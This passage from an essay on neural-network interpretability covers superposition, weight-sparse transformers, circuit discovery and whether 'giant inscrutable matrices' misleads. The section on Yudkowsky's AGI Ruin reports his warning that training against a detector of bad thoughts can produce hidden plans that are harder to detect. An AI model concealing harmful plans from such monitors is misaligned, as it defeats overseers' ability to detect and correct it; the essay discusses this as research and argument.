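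The theorem also concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat them, whereas a language model only has to predict text. Legg gives the example of a predictor that always guesses 0. It eventually succeeds on any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with 0s forever, although the sequence is far more complex than the predictor. So the theorem doesn't determine how complex a predictor of English must be. Such a predictor probably has to be very complex, but that is because English text depends on a huge number of facts that no general rule would supply, such as the name of Mongolia's capital.

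Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem becomes an obstacle when mathematicians study predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. The theorem is that any sufficiently rich system of proof leaves some true statements unprovable. This limits what people can prove about powerful AI systems, though it may not limit how well they can interpret those systems.

### Simple algorithms that become complicated

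Some AI safety researchers have hoped to make AI safe by writing an elegant algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, uses Legg's theorem to argue against this hope. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". Something similar already happens with language models. The code that trains a transformer is not very complicated, but people care about how well the trained model learns from a prompt, and that model is extremely complicated.

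Wyeth also argues from compression. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would let someone compress it further. If understanding the world means finding a shorter description of it, a system that understood the world deeply would look like noise to an outsider.

Another argument uses Blum's speedup theorem, which proves that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. A reader of the essay explained that in the standard example, the faster programs skip long calculations by storing the answers in a table, so they need larger tables as they get faster.

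Wyeth describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", which seems fair, since the problems in Blum's theorem are artificial and today's networks are far from perfectly compressed. *Interpretable by design*, a forum post arguing that readable networks are probably possible, cites evidence that engineers can compress models to about one bit per weight, when 16 bits is common. It also takes nearly the opposite view of compression, that interpretability usually consists of compressing things and dividing them into discrete parts. Both views can be right, depending on the kind of compression. Giving a circle's centre and radius shortens a long list of points on it and helps a reader understand them, while putting the list in a zip file only makes it shorter.

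Byrnes argues for complexity without any theorems. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, he asks whether the source code of a readable AI would say that tyres are usually black. If it did, programmers would have to write down every such fact, which is unrealistic, and the code would be horribly complicated because the world is. If it didn't, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns about tyres. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky has always called GPT-3 inscrutable. Byrnes couldn't tell what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind.

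One reply was that people might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores concepts in a known format and gives each a known function. Even if it learned a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read, a person could still look up the one for tyres. Another reply was that people could accept an unreadable store of facts if they could read the system's values, which might be much simpler. Nobody has built either kind of system with the abilities of a modern language model. Byrnes's dilemma does show that any system with those abilities must contain an enormous amount of information, but whether a person could find a particular fact in it depends on how the system stores that fact.

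### Three features on two neurons

Neural networks often store facts in a way that makes them hard to find, even when the facts are simple. Suppose a network has to record whether a photograph contains a dog, a bridge or a lemon. With three neurons, it could use one for each. With only two, it can use superposition and give each feature a direction instead of a neuron of its own:

dog = (1, 0)

bridge = (−0.5, 0.87)

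lemon = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. The two neurons hold the sum of the directions for whatever is in the photograph. To check for a lemon, the network multiplies the first neuron's value by −0.5 and the second's by −0.87, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. It checks for dogs and bridges in the same way.

| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog score | Bridge score | Lemon score |
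|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and bridge | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's scores are correct for photographs with one object, partly wrong for those with two, and the same for all three objects as for none. Whether this is better than giving each neuron a single object depends on how often the objects appear together. If each appears independently in 10% of photographs, exactly two appear in 2.7% and all three in 0.1%. The total squared error in the scores then averages 0.027 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.0165 per photograph. A network that used one neuron for dogs and the other for bridges, and always gave lemons the same best-guess score, would average 0.09. But if each object appeared in half of all photographs, the network using superposition would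 average 0.56 and the one ignoring lemons 0.25.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks of this kind and found that they did the same. When features were common, the networks gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two dimensions as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that sharing neurons like this lets a model represent more concepts with the same training compute.

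The first neuron in the example has a value of 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both bridges and lemons, so no ordinary name would fit it. The subject matter is just three yes-or-no facts, so the difficulty here comes from the way the network stores them.

In a real network, though, the subject matter also adds to the difficulty. A network uses superposition because it has more features to represent than room for them, and a more varied subject makes the shortage worse. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network may be doing the same thing as an imaginary, much larger network that keeps every feature separate. If they are right, engineers should be able to make a network easier to read without changing what it learns about, but they would have to make it much bigger.

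### The same task with fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

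They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

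Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary "dense" model that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since removing them and keeping everything else severely damaged performance.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes (neurons or similar single channels) and nine connections. Near the start of the model, one channel becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first channel to find the mark and copies the second channel's value. This value determines which mark the model outputs.

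A harder task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 symbols give only 0.02. The model did often fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model also taught the researchers something about ordinary networks.

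Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and prediction, but they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of the field, describes the same trade-off and says that scaling past this size is still difficult.

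The factor of 16 also measures the size of a circuit, not how well a person understands it. The researchers examined only three circuits closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

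Freezing parts of a model may also mislead, because it can put the model into states that never occurred in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for explanations of how much each input or part matters. The explanation must correctly predict the effect of changing the model's inputs or internal state, and training must have included changes of that kind. Gao and colleagues' test probably doesn't meet the second condition, and they acknowledge that the test is imperfect.

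*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in several models, including a sparse and a dense one trained on the same kind of simple stories. It reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a network with 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs at five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zeros. As its title indicates, results about circuits depend on how researchers extract and compare them, so another method might not give a factor of 16.

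Sparse models may also help people interpret dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translated between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

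### Local connections and hardware

Dense networks may be popular partly because they suit the available chips. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) argues that GPUs, which most developers use to train AI, exchange so much information so quickly that engineers can connect everything in one layer to everything in the next. If communication between parts were slower, designers would have to keep related calculations close together and make each part do more. Seet and colleagues expect such "localised" systems to be easier to interpret, because they would mix many inputs together only when doing so greatly improved predictions.

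They report no experiments of their own and rely largely on analogy. Decision trees and models that add up one curve per input are localised in this sense, and they can compete with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones. The researchers also point out that Liu, Gan and Tegmark's penalty on long connections reduced performance only slightly, though the tasks were small.

Seet and colleagues use the brain as an example of a working localised system. Its signals travel slowly, and doctors can treat some conditions by stimulating one small region. But they admit that the brain isn't interpretable in the way they want, because neurons compute functions that don't match the ones people use in mathematics. This weakens their case, because an artificial system whose parts each did more could have the same problem. It would have fewer connections to trace, but each part would be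 harder to understand.

Suitable hardware is also a long way off. Seet and colleagues compare six options, from digital electronics to molecular machines. They rate three of the four most expressive as speculative, and the fourth, mechanical computing, is extremely slow. Their argument is more useful as a reason not to assume that sparse models will always need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. Software designed for sparse calculations could reduce that figure, though Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

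### Guessing how the world divides up

Wentworth thinks designing networks to be readable is likely to fail for another reason. In his dialogue *Why not just train for interpretability* (2025), an imaginary researcher called Simplicio suggests building networks shaped like decision trees. Wentworth replies that people already tried combining many trees, in random forests. He says the forests performed poorly by today's standards, and working out what their parts represented was much the same problem as it is for neural networks.

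He compares Simplicio to someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, changing it at random won't help. In his view, the world divides naturally into parts, and so does a network trained on it, but people have to investigate to find those parts. Someone who guesses wrong will see only a mess, which shows that the guess was wrong but gives almost no clue to the right answer. Sparsity penalties have the same weakness, because the designer still has to guess what should be sparse and how to measure it.

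Wentworth thinks the world divides up quite cleanly and that people don't yet know where the divisions are, so he doesn't blame the difficulty on the world being hopelessly complicated.

One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models replied that the evidence already rules out the strongest version of this argument, that a guess about how a network works must be almost right before it helps. Sparse autoencoders use the crude guess that only a few features are active at a time, yet their features seem closer to real concepts than single neurons do. Also requiring sparse connections between features brought researchers slightly closer still. The quotation-mark circuit supports this reply, but the evidence on autoencoders is more mixed, since different training runs find different features.

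Another participant said that such methods barely make a network clearer when applied weakly, and severely limit what it can do when applied strongly. But a constraint that matched the real structure of the world could make a network both clearer and more capable, because training would no longer have to find that structure. The weight-sparse researcher thought the efficiency estimate was pessimistic, since the team had barely tried to be efficient, and said that a readable system 100 times behind the best ones would still be extremely valuable.

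A synthetic biologist described trying to interpret a network that models DNA, and the results supported Wentworth's view. After several months of adjusting the network, the biologist found neurons that matched many known concepts, but not two well-known DNA patterns, each 22 letters long. The biologist had hoped to find one neuron for each pattern but found groups of neurons, each of which responded to a single position within a pattern. This would have been impossible to guess beforehand. The most helpful tool was a simple chart of how similar the network's internal activity was at different positions, which assumed very little about how the network organised information.

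### How far people have read existing networks

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer could write this in one line, but the network had learned to use trigonometry. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score made up of several terms of the form

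cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

with a different whole number k in each. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. One term isn't enough to identify the answer reliably, because with k = 1 the numbers on either side of it still score 0.998. But a wrong answer that scores well for one value of k tends to score badly for others, so the total picks out the right one.

Modular addition is very simple, so the subject matter can't explain why it took research to discover how a network does it. But the network's method turned out to be orderly, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can check it.

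Large language models are much harder to interpret. According to Gao and colleagues, an earlier method that built circuits from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on commercial models. It approximates some of a model's internal calculations with features that are easier to name, then graphs how those features affect one another and the output. The graphs cover many kinds of behaviour, but according to Gao and colleagues they don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. The connections that should hold for every prompt are also noisy, so to get a clear graph researchers have to make a new one for each prompt.

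By 2026, researchers could find circuits automatically. *MechRL* (2026) describes a program trained to remove connections from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, while keeping a chosen behaviour intact. The same program found a circuit for each of twelve behaviours, and for another it had not been trained on. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if each attention head or block of neurons counts as one node. But a block contains millions of weights, so a circuit like this shows which large parts matter without explaining what happens inside them.

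Such circuits can account for much of a model's performance on a narrow task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits limited to 5% of each model's size, in GPT-2 and in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On its scale, 1 roughly means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The circuits scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the tasks for which researchers had found them, but at most 0.55, and sometimes below zero, on a different task.

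*GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, looked for circuits that kept at least 80% of a model's performance on tasks such as predicting a pronoun. In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it enlarged the circuits in steps of 10,000 connections. The paper calls a circuit of 10,000 connections quite small because it is under 1% of the total, but such a circuit is too large to follow by hand, unlike the nine connections for quotation marks. A circuit found for one task could also work better on a second task than the circuit found for that second task, so it is risky to say that a circuit belongs to a particular task.

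All these figures measure how much of a model's performance a circuit reproduces on tasks that researchers chose beforehand. Those tasks are a tiny part of what a language model can do, and people may understand far less of the behaviour than the circuit reproduces.

### How much each cause can explain

When the subject is very simple, the network accounts for almost all the difficulty. Modular addition needs one line of code, and the photographs in the superposition example involve three yes-or-no facts. In these cases, 1a3orn is wrong to claim that the difficulty of interpreting networks comes "hardly at all" from their being networks.

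With Python code, the network's wiring still matters a great deal. The sparse and dense models learned from the same code and predicted it equally well, so the subject matter can't explain why the dense model's circuits were 16 times larger. That ratio doesn't measure how much of the difficulty the network caused, because a circuit 16 times smaller may be more or less than 16 times easier to understand. But the experiment does show that a large part of the complexity could be avoided at equal performance by using more computation.

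The amount a language model knows is a separate obstacle to understanding the whole model. Suppose a model had a million separate behaviours, and each had a circuit as clear as the one for quotation marks. At one day per circuit, a researcher working 250 days a year would need 4,000 years to read them all. Automatic methods might shorten this enormously, but there would still be a million behaviours to go through, however the network was wired. The subject matter therefore explains much of why nobody can understand a whole language model, though any one thing the model has learned is hard to find and isolate largely because of the network.

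1a3orn's practical conclusion is better supported than the explanation behind it. Developers who want the most capable system for their money can't currently choose a sparse network, because reaching the same ability would cost at least 100 times as much. That could change if researchers find cheaper ways to train sparse networks, or constraints that match the structure of the world.

Nobody knows whether the advantage of sparse networks would grow or shrink on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, sparsity would help less and less as models improved, and 1a3orn's view would be more accurate for the most capable systems than for the small ones that researchers have managed to interpret.

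## How a true description of a system can mislead

Most people learn how little anyone understands language models from short descriptions. One that became common among writers on AI safety is "giant inscrutable matrices". The description is true, since a model's weights fill enormous grids of numbers and nobody can say what most of them do. But a true description can still mislead by fitting every possibility equally well, implying a contrast that nobody has established, or presenting people's ignorance as a property of the system.

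### What Yudkowsky uses the phrase to warn of

According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said in the six-minute talk that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He called them "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" (the usual computer format for numbers with fractions), which developers nudge towards better performance until they "inexplicably start working". He then asked what would happen if people built something smarter than themselves that they understood this poorly.

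He did not claim that the matrices would stay unreadable forever. He said he expected people could solve the wider problem of making a superhuman AI safe if they had unlimited time and retries, but he feared that the first serious mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

He gives more specific warnings in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He writes that graphs of a transformer's attention don't help someone who needs to know whether the system was planning to kill people. Finding such a plan in the matrices would not be enough either, because knowing that a medium-strength system has one doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system without one. If developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He also thinks that whatever lies behind GPT-3's numbers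 is probably so alien that it would make little sense to people even if they could see it.

The phrase alone doesn't show that only the warning about attention graphs depends mainly on the matrices being hard to read. The warnings about plans and detectors would still apply if somebody could partly read the matrices. The warning about alien contents attributes much of the difficulty to what the network has learned, so on this point Yudkowsky is closer to 1a3orn than the phrase suggests.

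### An astronomer in 1600

1a3orn thinks the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" encourages confused thinking and an unwarranted sense of mystery, the latter especially among newcomers. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes an imaginary astronomer in 1600 who keeps talking about the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars. The astronomer looks at the vast tables of measurements from Tycho Brahe's observatory and says they don't look promising, so people might need an entirely different way of understanding the stars.

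Johannes Kepler used Brahe's tables to discover the laws of planetary motion. One of these laws is that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, when time is measured in years and distance in multiples of the Earth's distance. In modern figures, Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years, so the square and the cube are both about 3.54. Jupiter is 5.203 times as far and takes 11.86 years, so both are about 141. Nobody could see this rule by looking down columns of observations, but it could be worked out from them. The astronomer's advice would have led his students away from the best evidence they had.

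The example relies on hindsight, though. Planets turned out to follow short laws, but a table of dice throws from 1600 would have looked just as unpromising, and nobody would have found a law in it. One reviewer of the post thought its argument had become more credible since Anthropic's researchers extracted readable features from a commercial language model. The reviewer added that people can make sense of such systems as long as they are organised, regular and repeatable. Nobody knows how much of a large language model meets that condition.

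The astronomer also could not choose which planets to study, whereas an AI company can choose what to build, so "Look for something easier to understand" is more reasonable advice about AI, if something easier exists. Kepler found this law in 1618, about 18 years after he began working with Brahe. Nobody was in danger while he worked, but Yudkowsky's argument is largely about running out of time.

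### Unreadable numbers that people understand

Ordinary software is also a mass of unreadable numbers by the time it runs. Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns a + b. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can turn this function into four numbers on a PC running Linux:

141, 4, 55, 195

A large program contains millions of these numbers, and almost nobody could follow them without help. "A giant file of inscrutable numbers" is a true description of a word processor, but nobody concludes from it that people can't understand word processors.

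The word "matrices" also applies both to systems people understand and to systems they don't. The hospital's linear model was a grid of 1,040 by 128 weights. The network that learned modular addition also consisted of matrices, and researchers worked out its method.

Unlike a compiled program, a language model never had a readable version. Describing it as "matrices of numbers" leaves out this important difference.

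Bayes' rule shows how much such a description should change somebody's mind. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that people cannot understand a certain system, so her odds are 70 to 30. Somebody then truthfully tells her that the system is a giant grid of numbers. Her new odds should be:

new odds = old odds × p(description | cannot be understood) ÷ p(description | can be understood)

If the system would be a grid of numbers either way, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay at 70 to 30 and her belief at 70%. But if she treats the description as three times as likely for a system that people cannot understand, her odds become 210 to 30, or 7 to 1, and her belief rises to 87.5% even though she has learned nothing relevant.

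The mistake can compound. If she hears the phrase from a second person and triples her odds again, she reaches 95.5%. The table uses invented figures to compare this with evidence that does bear on the question. Each row starts from 70%.

| What the listener learns | Change in her odds | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a grid of numbers, and she judges this correctly | × 1 | 70% |
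| The system is a grid of numbers, and she misjudges this once | × 3 | 87.5% |
| Two people tell her so, and she misjudges it twice | × 9 | 95.5% |
| A skilled team spent a year trying to explain the system and failed | × 1.5 | 77.8% |
| The team fully explained one of the system's behaviours | × 0.5 | 53.8% |

The factor of 1.5 would be right if such a team had a 90% chance of failing with a system that people cannot understand and a 60% chance of failing with one they can. Here, a year of failed research should affect her less than the phrase did. The next section covers experiments on whether real listeners overreact in this way.

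### Contrasts that a speaker implies

In his 1967 lecture "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words state. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating by saying enough, telling the truth, staying relevant and being clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for a further meaning that would explain it. Grice called this meaning an implicature.

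In Paul Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The professor writes only that the student has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, but readers will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a professor who could praise the student's philosophy would have done so.

The phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" can have a similar effect. A listener assumes the speaker mentioned matrices because they matter. There would be little reason to mention them if any equally capable system would be just as hard to read, so the listener infers that some other kind of system would be easier to read.

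Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. For example, someone could consistently say, "These models are giant inscrutable matrices, and anything else that did the same job would be just as inscrutable." The contrast with clearer systems is therefore not part of the literal meaning of "giant inscrutable matrices."

Some people state the contrast, or come close to it, as 1a3orn says Yudkowsky has. Stating it makes it easier to challenge, because critics can ask which clearer system the speaker means and what evidence supports the claim. When a speaker only implies the contrast, listeners may accept it without anyone having to defend it.

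The experiments with small trees and weight-sparse transformers give the contrast some support, but nobody has shown that a readable system could match a current language model at a cost developers would accept.

People also draw different practical lessons from the phrase. 1a3orn objects to it mainly because it distracts people with alternatives that probably don't exist, but admits that a lack of alternatives doesn't make matrices easier to interpret. Others agree that more readable alternatives have failed for decades, and conclude that the world should permanently stop developing AI.

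### Ignorance described as a property of the system

Whether an object is inscrutable depends partly on who is trying to understand it, what tools they have and how long they have spent. The word can mislead because it seems to describe only the object, as "heavy" does. For example, scholars could not read Linear B, a script on clay tablets from ancient Greece, until 1952. It became readable because Michael Ventris worked out that it recorded an early form of Greek, not because the tablets had changed.

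1a3orn makes the general point that confusion about a thing is a feature of people's minds and not part of the thing. For example, the modular-addition network's weights were the same before and after researchers worked out that it used trigonometry, so calling it "inscrutable" would have become false without any change in the network.

But 1a3orn goes too far in adding that everything can be understood. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, an older script from Crete, and perhaps too few tablets survive for anyone ever to read it. Some obstacles to understanding a system are also properties of the system. The number of weights in a network doesn't depend on who is looking at it, and the proofs by Barceló and colleagues concern how much computation it takes to answer certain questions, regardless of who asks.

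A more careful speaker could say, "Researchers have explained a few behaviours of this model and don't know what most of its weights do," which describes the present state of knowledge without implying that it is permanent. People can also make the opposite mistake and think they understand a part they have never tested because it has a label like "sprinkler".

### "Just" multiplying matrices

Yudkowsky mentions matrices to suggest that something dangerous might be going on inside a language model. People who doubt that these models can think may use the same fact to suggest that nothing interesting is going on, by saying that a model is "just" multiplying matrices. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this habit "Justaism" in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They complain that people who dismiss language models this way don't specify or demonstrate the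 critical abilities that the models supposedly lack. Cappelen and Dever (2025) also criticise the "Just an X" sceptic in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define the redescription fallacy as arguing that a system cannot have some mental capacity simply because one can explain its workings in less abstract terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that a piano cannot produce harmony. The same reasoning would imply that brains cannot think, because brain activity consists of neurons firing.

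Such an argument becomes valid if it includes evidence that a system of that kind could never have the capacity. For instance, "this piano is just hammers and strings, so it cannot hold a note at constant volume for a minute" is a reasonable argument because a struck string fades, and it would be equally strong without the word "just".

Millière and Buckner suggest starting from a dismissive explanation of language models and looking for evidence against it, rather than assuming that the models are intelligent. Their example comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that could hold a perfect conversation by looking up answers that a huge team had prepared. A language model might work partly like this, since it can reproduce passages from its training data. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out, because a description of how it was built doesn't settle the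 question.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of the board game Othello, solely to predict the next move. They found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, its predictions changed to suit the altered position. The description "it just predicts the next move" was true, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the network kept track of the board.

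### What "next-token prediction" leaves unexplained

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both models predict the next token, so that description doesn't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg.

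Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also ask why a sceptic who says that a language model only predicts tokens wouldn't go further and say that it only crunches numbers and has nothing to do with words. Few people say this, because developers trained the model to predict words, and that training explains much about it. But developers usually go on to train models to answer questions and give advice that people rate highly. If training to predict words makes a model more than a number cruncher, they argue, this later training makes it more than a next-token predictor.

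They compare it with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after the manufacturer redesigned it for children. This argument is weaker than the one about baseball. It shows what people might reasonably call a language model, but renaming the model's function doesn't reveal what goes on inside the model.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that a dismissive explanation can replace one that refers to beliefs or reasoning only if it is the better explanation and the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

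Two explanations of the same behaviour are often compatible. People accept that somebody opened the fridge because she was hungry and also because certain nerves fired. Similarly, predicting the next word can involve reasoning. A model might complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by using logic or by recalling the sentence, and it would be predicting the next word in both cases.

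A simpler explanation is not always better, because it may predict too little. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's point of view says that she will look in the basket. If a language model gives this answer, it may be able to represent what other people believe, or it may have matched a familiar story. The first explanation predicts that the model will also succeed with very different stories, while the second predicts that it will fail when someone changes the details. "Matrix multiplication" and "next-token prediction" describe the model accurately in either case, so neither phrase predicts how it will do on other stories.

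*Deflating Deflationism* makes one important exception. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings. This may fully explain why a model says it has feelings, and it plausibly competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. The description of the training is informative here because it gives a specific reason to expect such reports even from a model with no feelings.

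The "next-token" description also covers only part of what people use. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts it as accurate but thinks it misleads people who treat it as complete. A company may connect a model to databases and other tools, feed the results back in and let it choose its next action. On a set of genetics questions, a system that gave a model access to genetic databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The comparison covers several different models, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. But knowing that all the models predict tokens would not have helped anyone guess the scores.

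### An argument that goes beyond "just"

Some sceptics avoid the redescription fallacy by saying which capacity matters and giving reasons to think that models lack it. For example, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs can have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

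One of those reasons concerns training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that language models are trained to predict tokens "from start to finish". They argue that any beliefs a model might have must be about which tokens tend to occur together, and that any intentions must be to predict tokens. A person who asks for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University is thinking about places, but on their account the model has only stored information about tokens.

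This inference from a model's training to its contents is the weakest part of their argument. Othello records are also only sequences of moves, yet the network trained on them formed a representation of the board. Many chatbots also receive later training based on people's ratings, so "from start to finish" leaves out part of their training. Neither objection shows that a model has the intentions that meaning requires. Representing a board internally is very different from meaning something by a sentence, and *Deflating Deflationism* defends only the modest view that people may sometimes be justified in attributing beliefs and desires, in an undemanding sense, to language models.

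Both sides can agree that trained models multiply matrices and predict tokens, so the dispute depends on what meaning requires and what researchers find inside the models.

### What the phrase gets right

The earlier calculation assumed that the listener was wondering whether people could ever understand the system. The same description can be very informative to someone with a different question. Suppose she sees a chatbot give dangerous medical advice and wants to know which engineer wrote the rule behind it. If she is told, "There is no such rule, only billions of numbers that training adjusted," she learns that her assumption was wrong. She also learns that the company may be unable to find the fault by searching its code, and that the fix may involve more training.

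A newcomer could easily make this mistake, because most familiar software follows instructions that somebody wrote. Lin cites studies of a related misunderstanding, in which users confused generating text with searching for it. Yudkowsky's sentence about nudging matrices until they start working takes only a few seconds to say and gives a fair idea of training. It would be hard to do much better in a six-minute talk.

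"Inscrutable" also describes a practical problem. A developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model needs the relevant question answered now, and it helps little that someone might understand the model in 50 years. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from the weights whether a system is secretly planning harm, which is the question Yudkowsky cares about most. The word is misleading mainly when a listener takes it to mean that no amount of work would help.

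Context helps to keep a true description from misleading. Lin points out that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand within a wider argument about language models' data, size and harms. It became misleading when people used it on its own as a general account of what the models are. "Giant inscrutable matrices" may mislead in the same way when it is quoted without the specific reasons for concern that Yudkowsky's essay gives alongside it.

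### Black boxes and white boxes

People who write about AI safety have described the same facts about neural networks in opposite ways. Engineers traditionally call a device a black box if they can observe its inputs and outputs but not what happens inside. In computer security, "white box" means that an investigator has full access to the inside. Some writers called neural networks white boxes in this sense, because developers can see and adjust every weight. Others called them black boxes because it might take decades of work to give a reasonable and intuitive explanation of why a model outputs A rather than B.

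Both sides were describing the same access to the weights, but one was talking about the access itself and the other about understanding. When they compared their claims, they found that they agreed on both points.

The terms "white box" and "black box" had made the two sides seem further apart than they were. "White box" suggests that people can see what is going on inside a system, and "black box" that they can't. One participant compared the terms to Trojan horses because they bring connotations into an argument along with their definitions. A writer on the "white box" side agreed to explain in a post that the definition came from computer security, and several people thought it best to drop both terms.

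They still disagreed about how much the lack of understanding matters. One participant argued that no complete description of a language model could be intuitive, because the model is too complex for a person to hold in mind. In this participant's view, people can interpret parts of it for particular purposes, much as they interpret a poem, but should not expect a single correct reading. The participant also thought that training on human feedback had done far more than interpretability research to make models behave well. Critics accepted that developers can train a model without understanding it, but thought the lack of an explanation was a serious safety problem. Stated without the two terms, the disagreement was about whether developers can make a model safe by adjusting weights that nobody can explain.

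## Experiments on explanations that add no information

The listener in the earlier calculation became more confident that nobody could understand a system after hearing a description irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have tested whether real people make similar mistakes, mostly using explanations of human behaviour. They usually ask people how satisfying an explanation is, not how likely a conclusion is.

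### Irrelevant facts about the brain

People who know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut overestimate how many others know it, an effect researchers call the curse of knowledge. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of somebody who knows less. A bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restates the finding. An experimenter can extend either explanation by saying that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, but this gives no reason for the overestimate.

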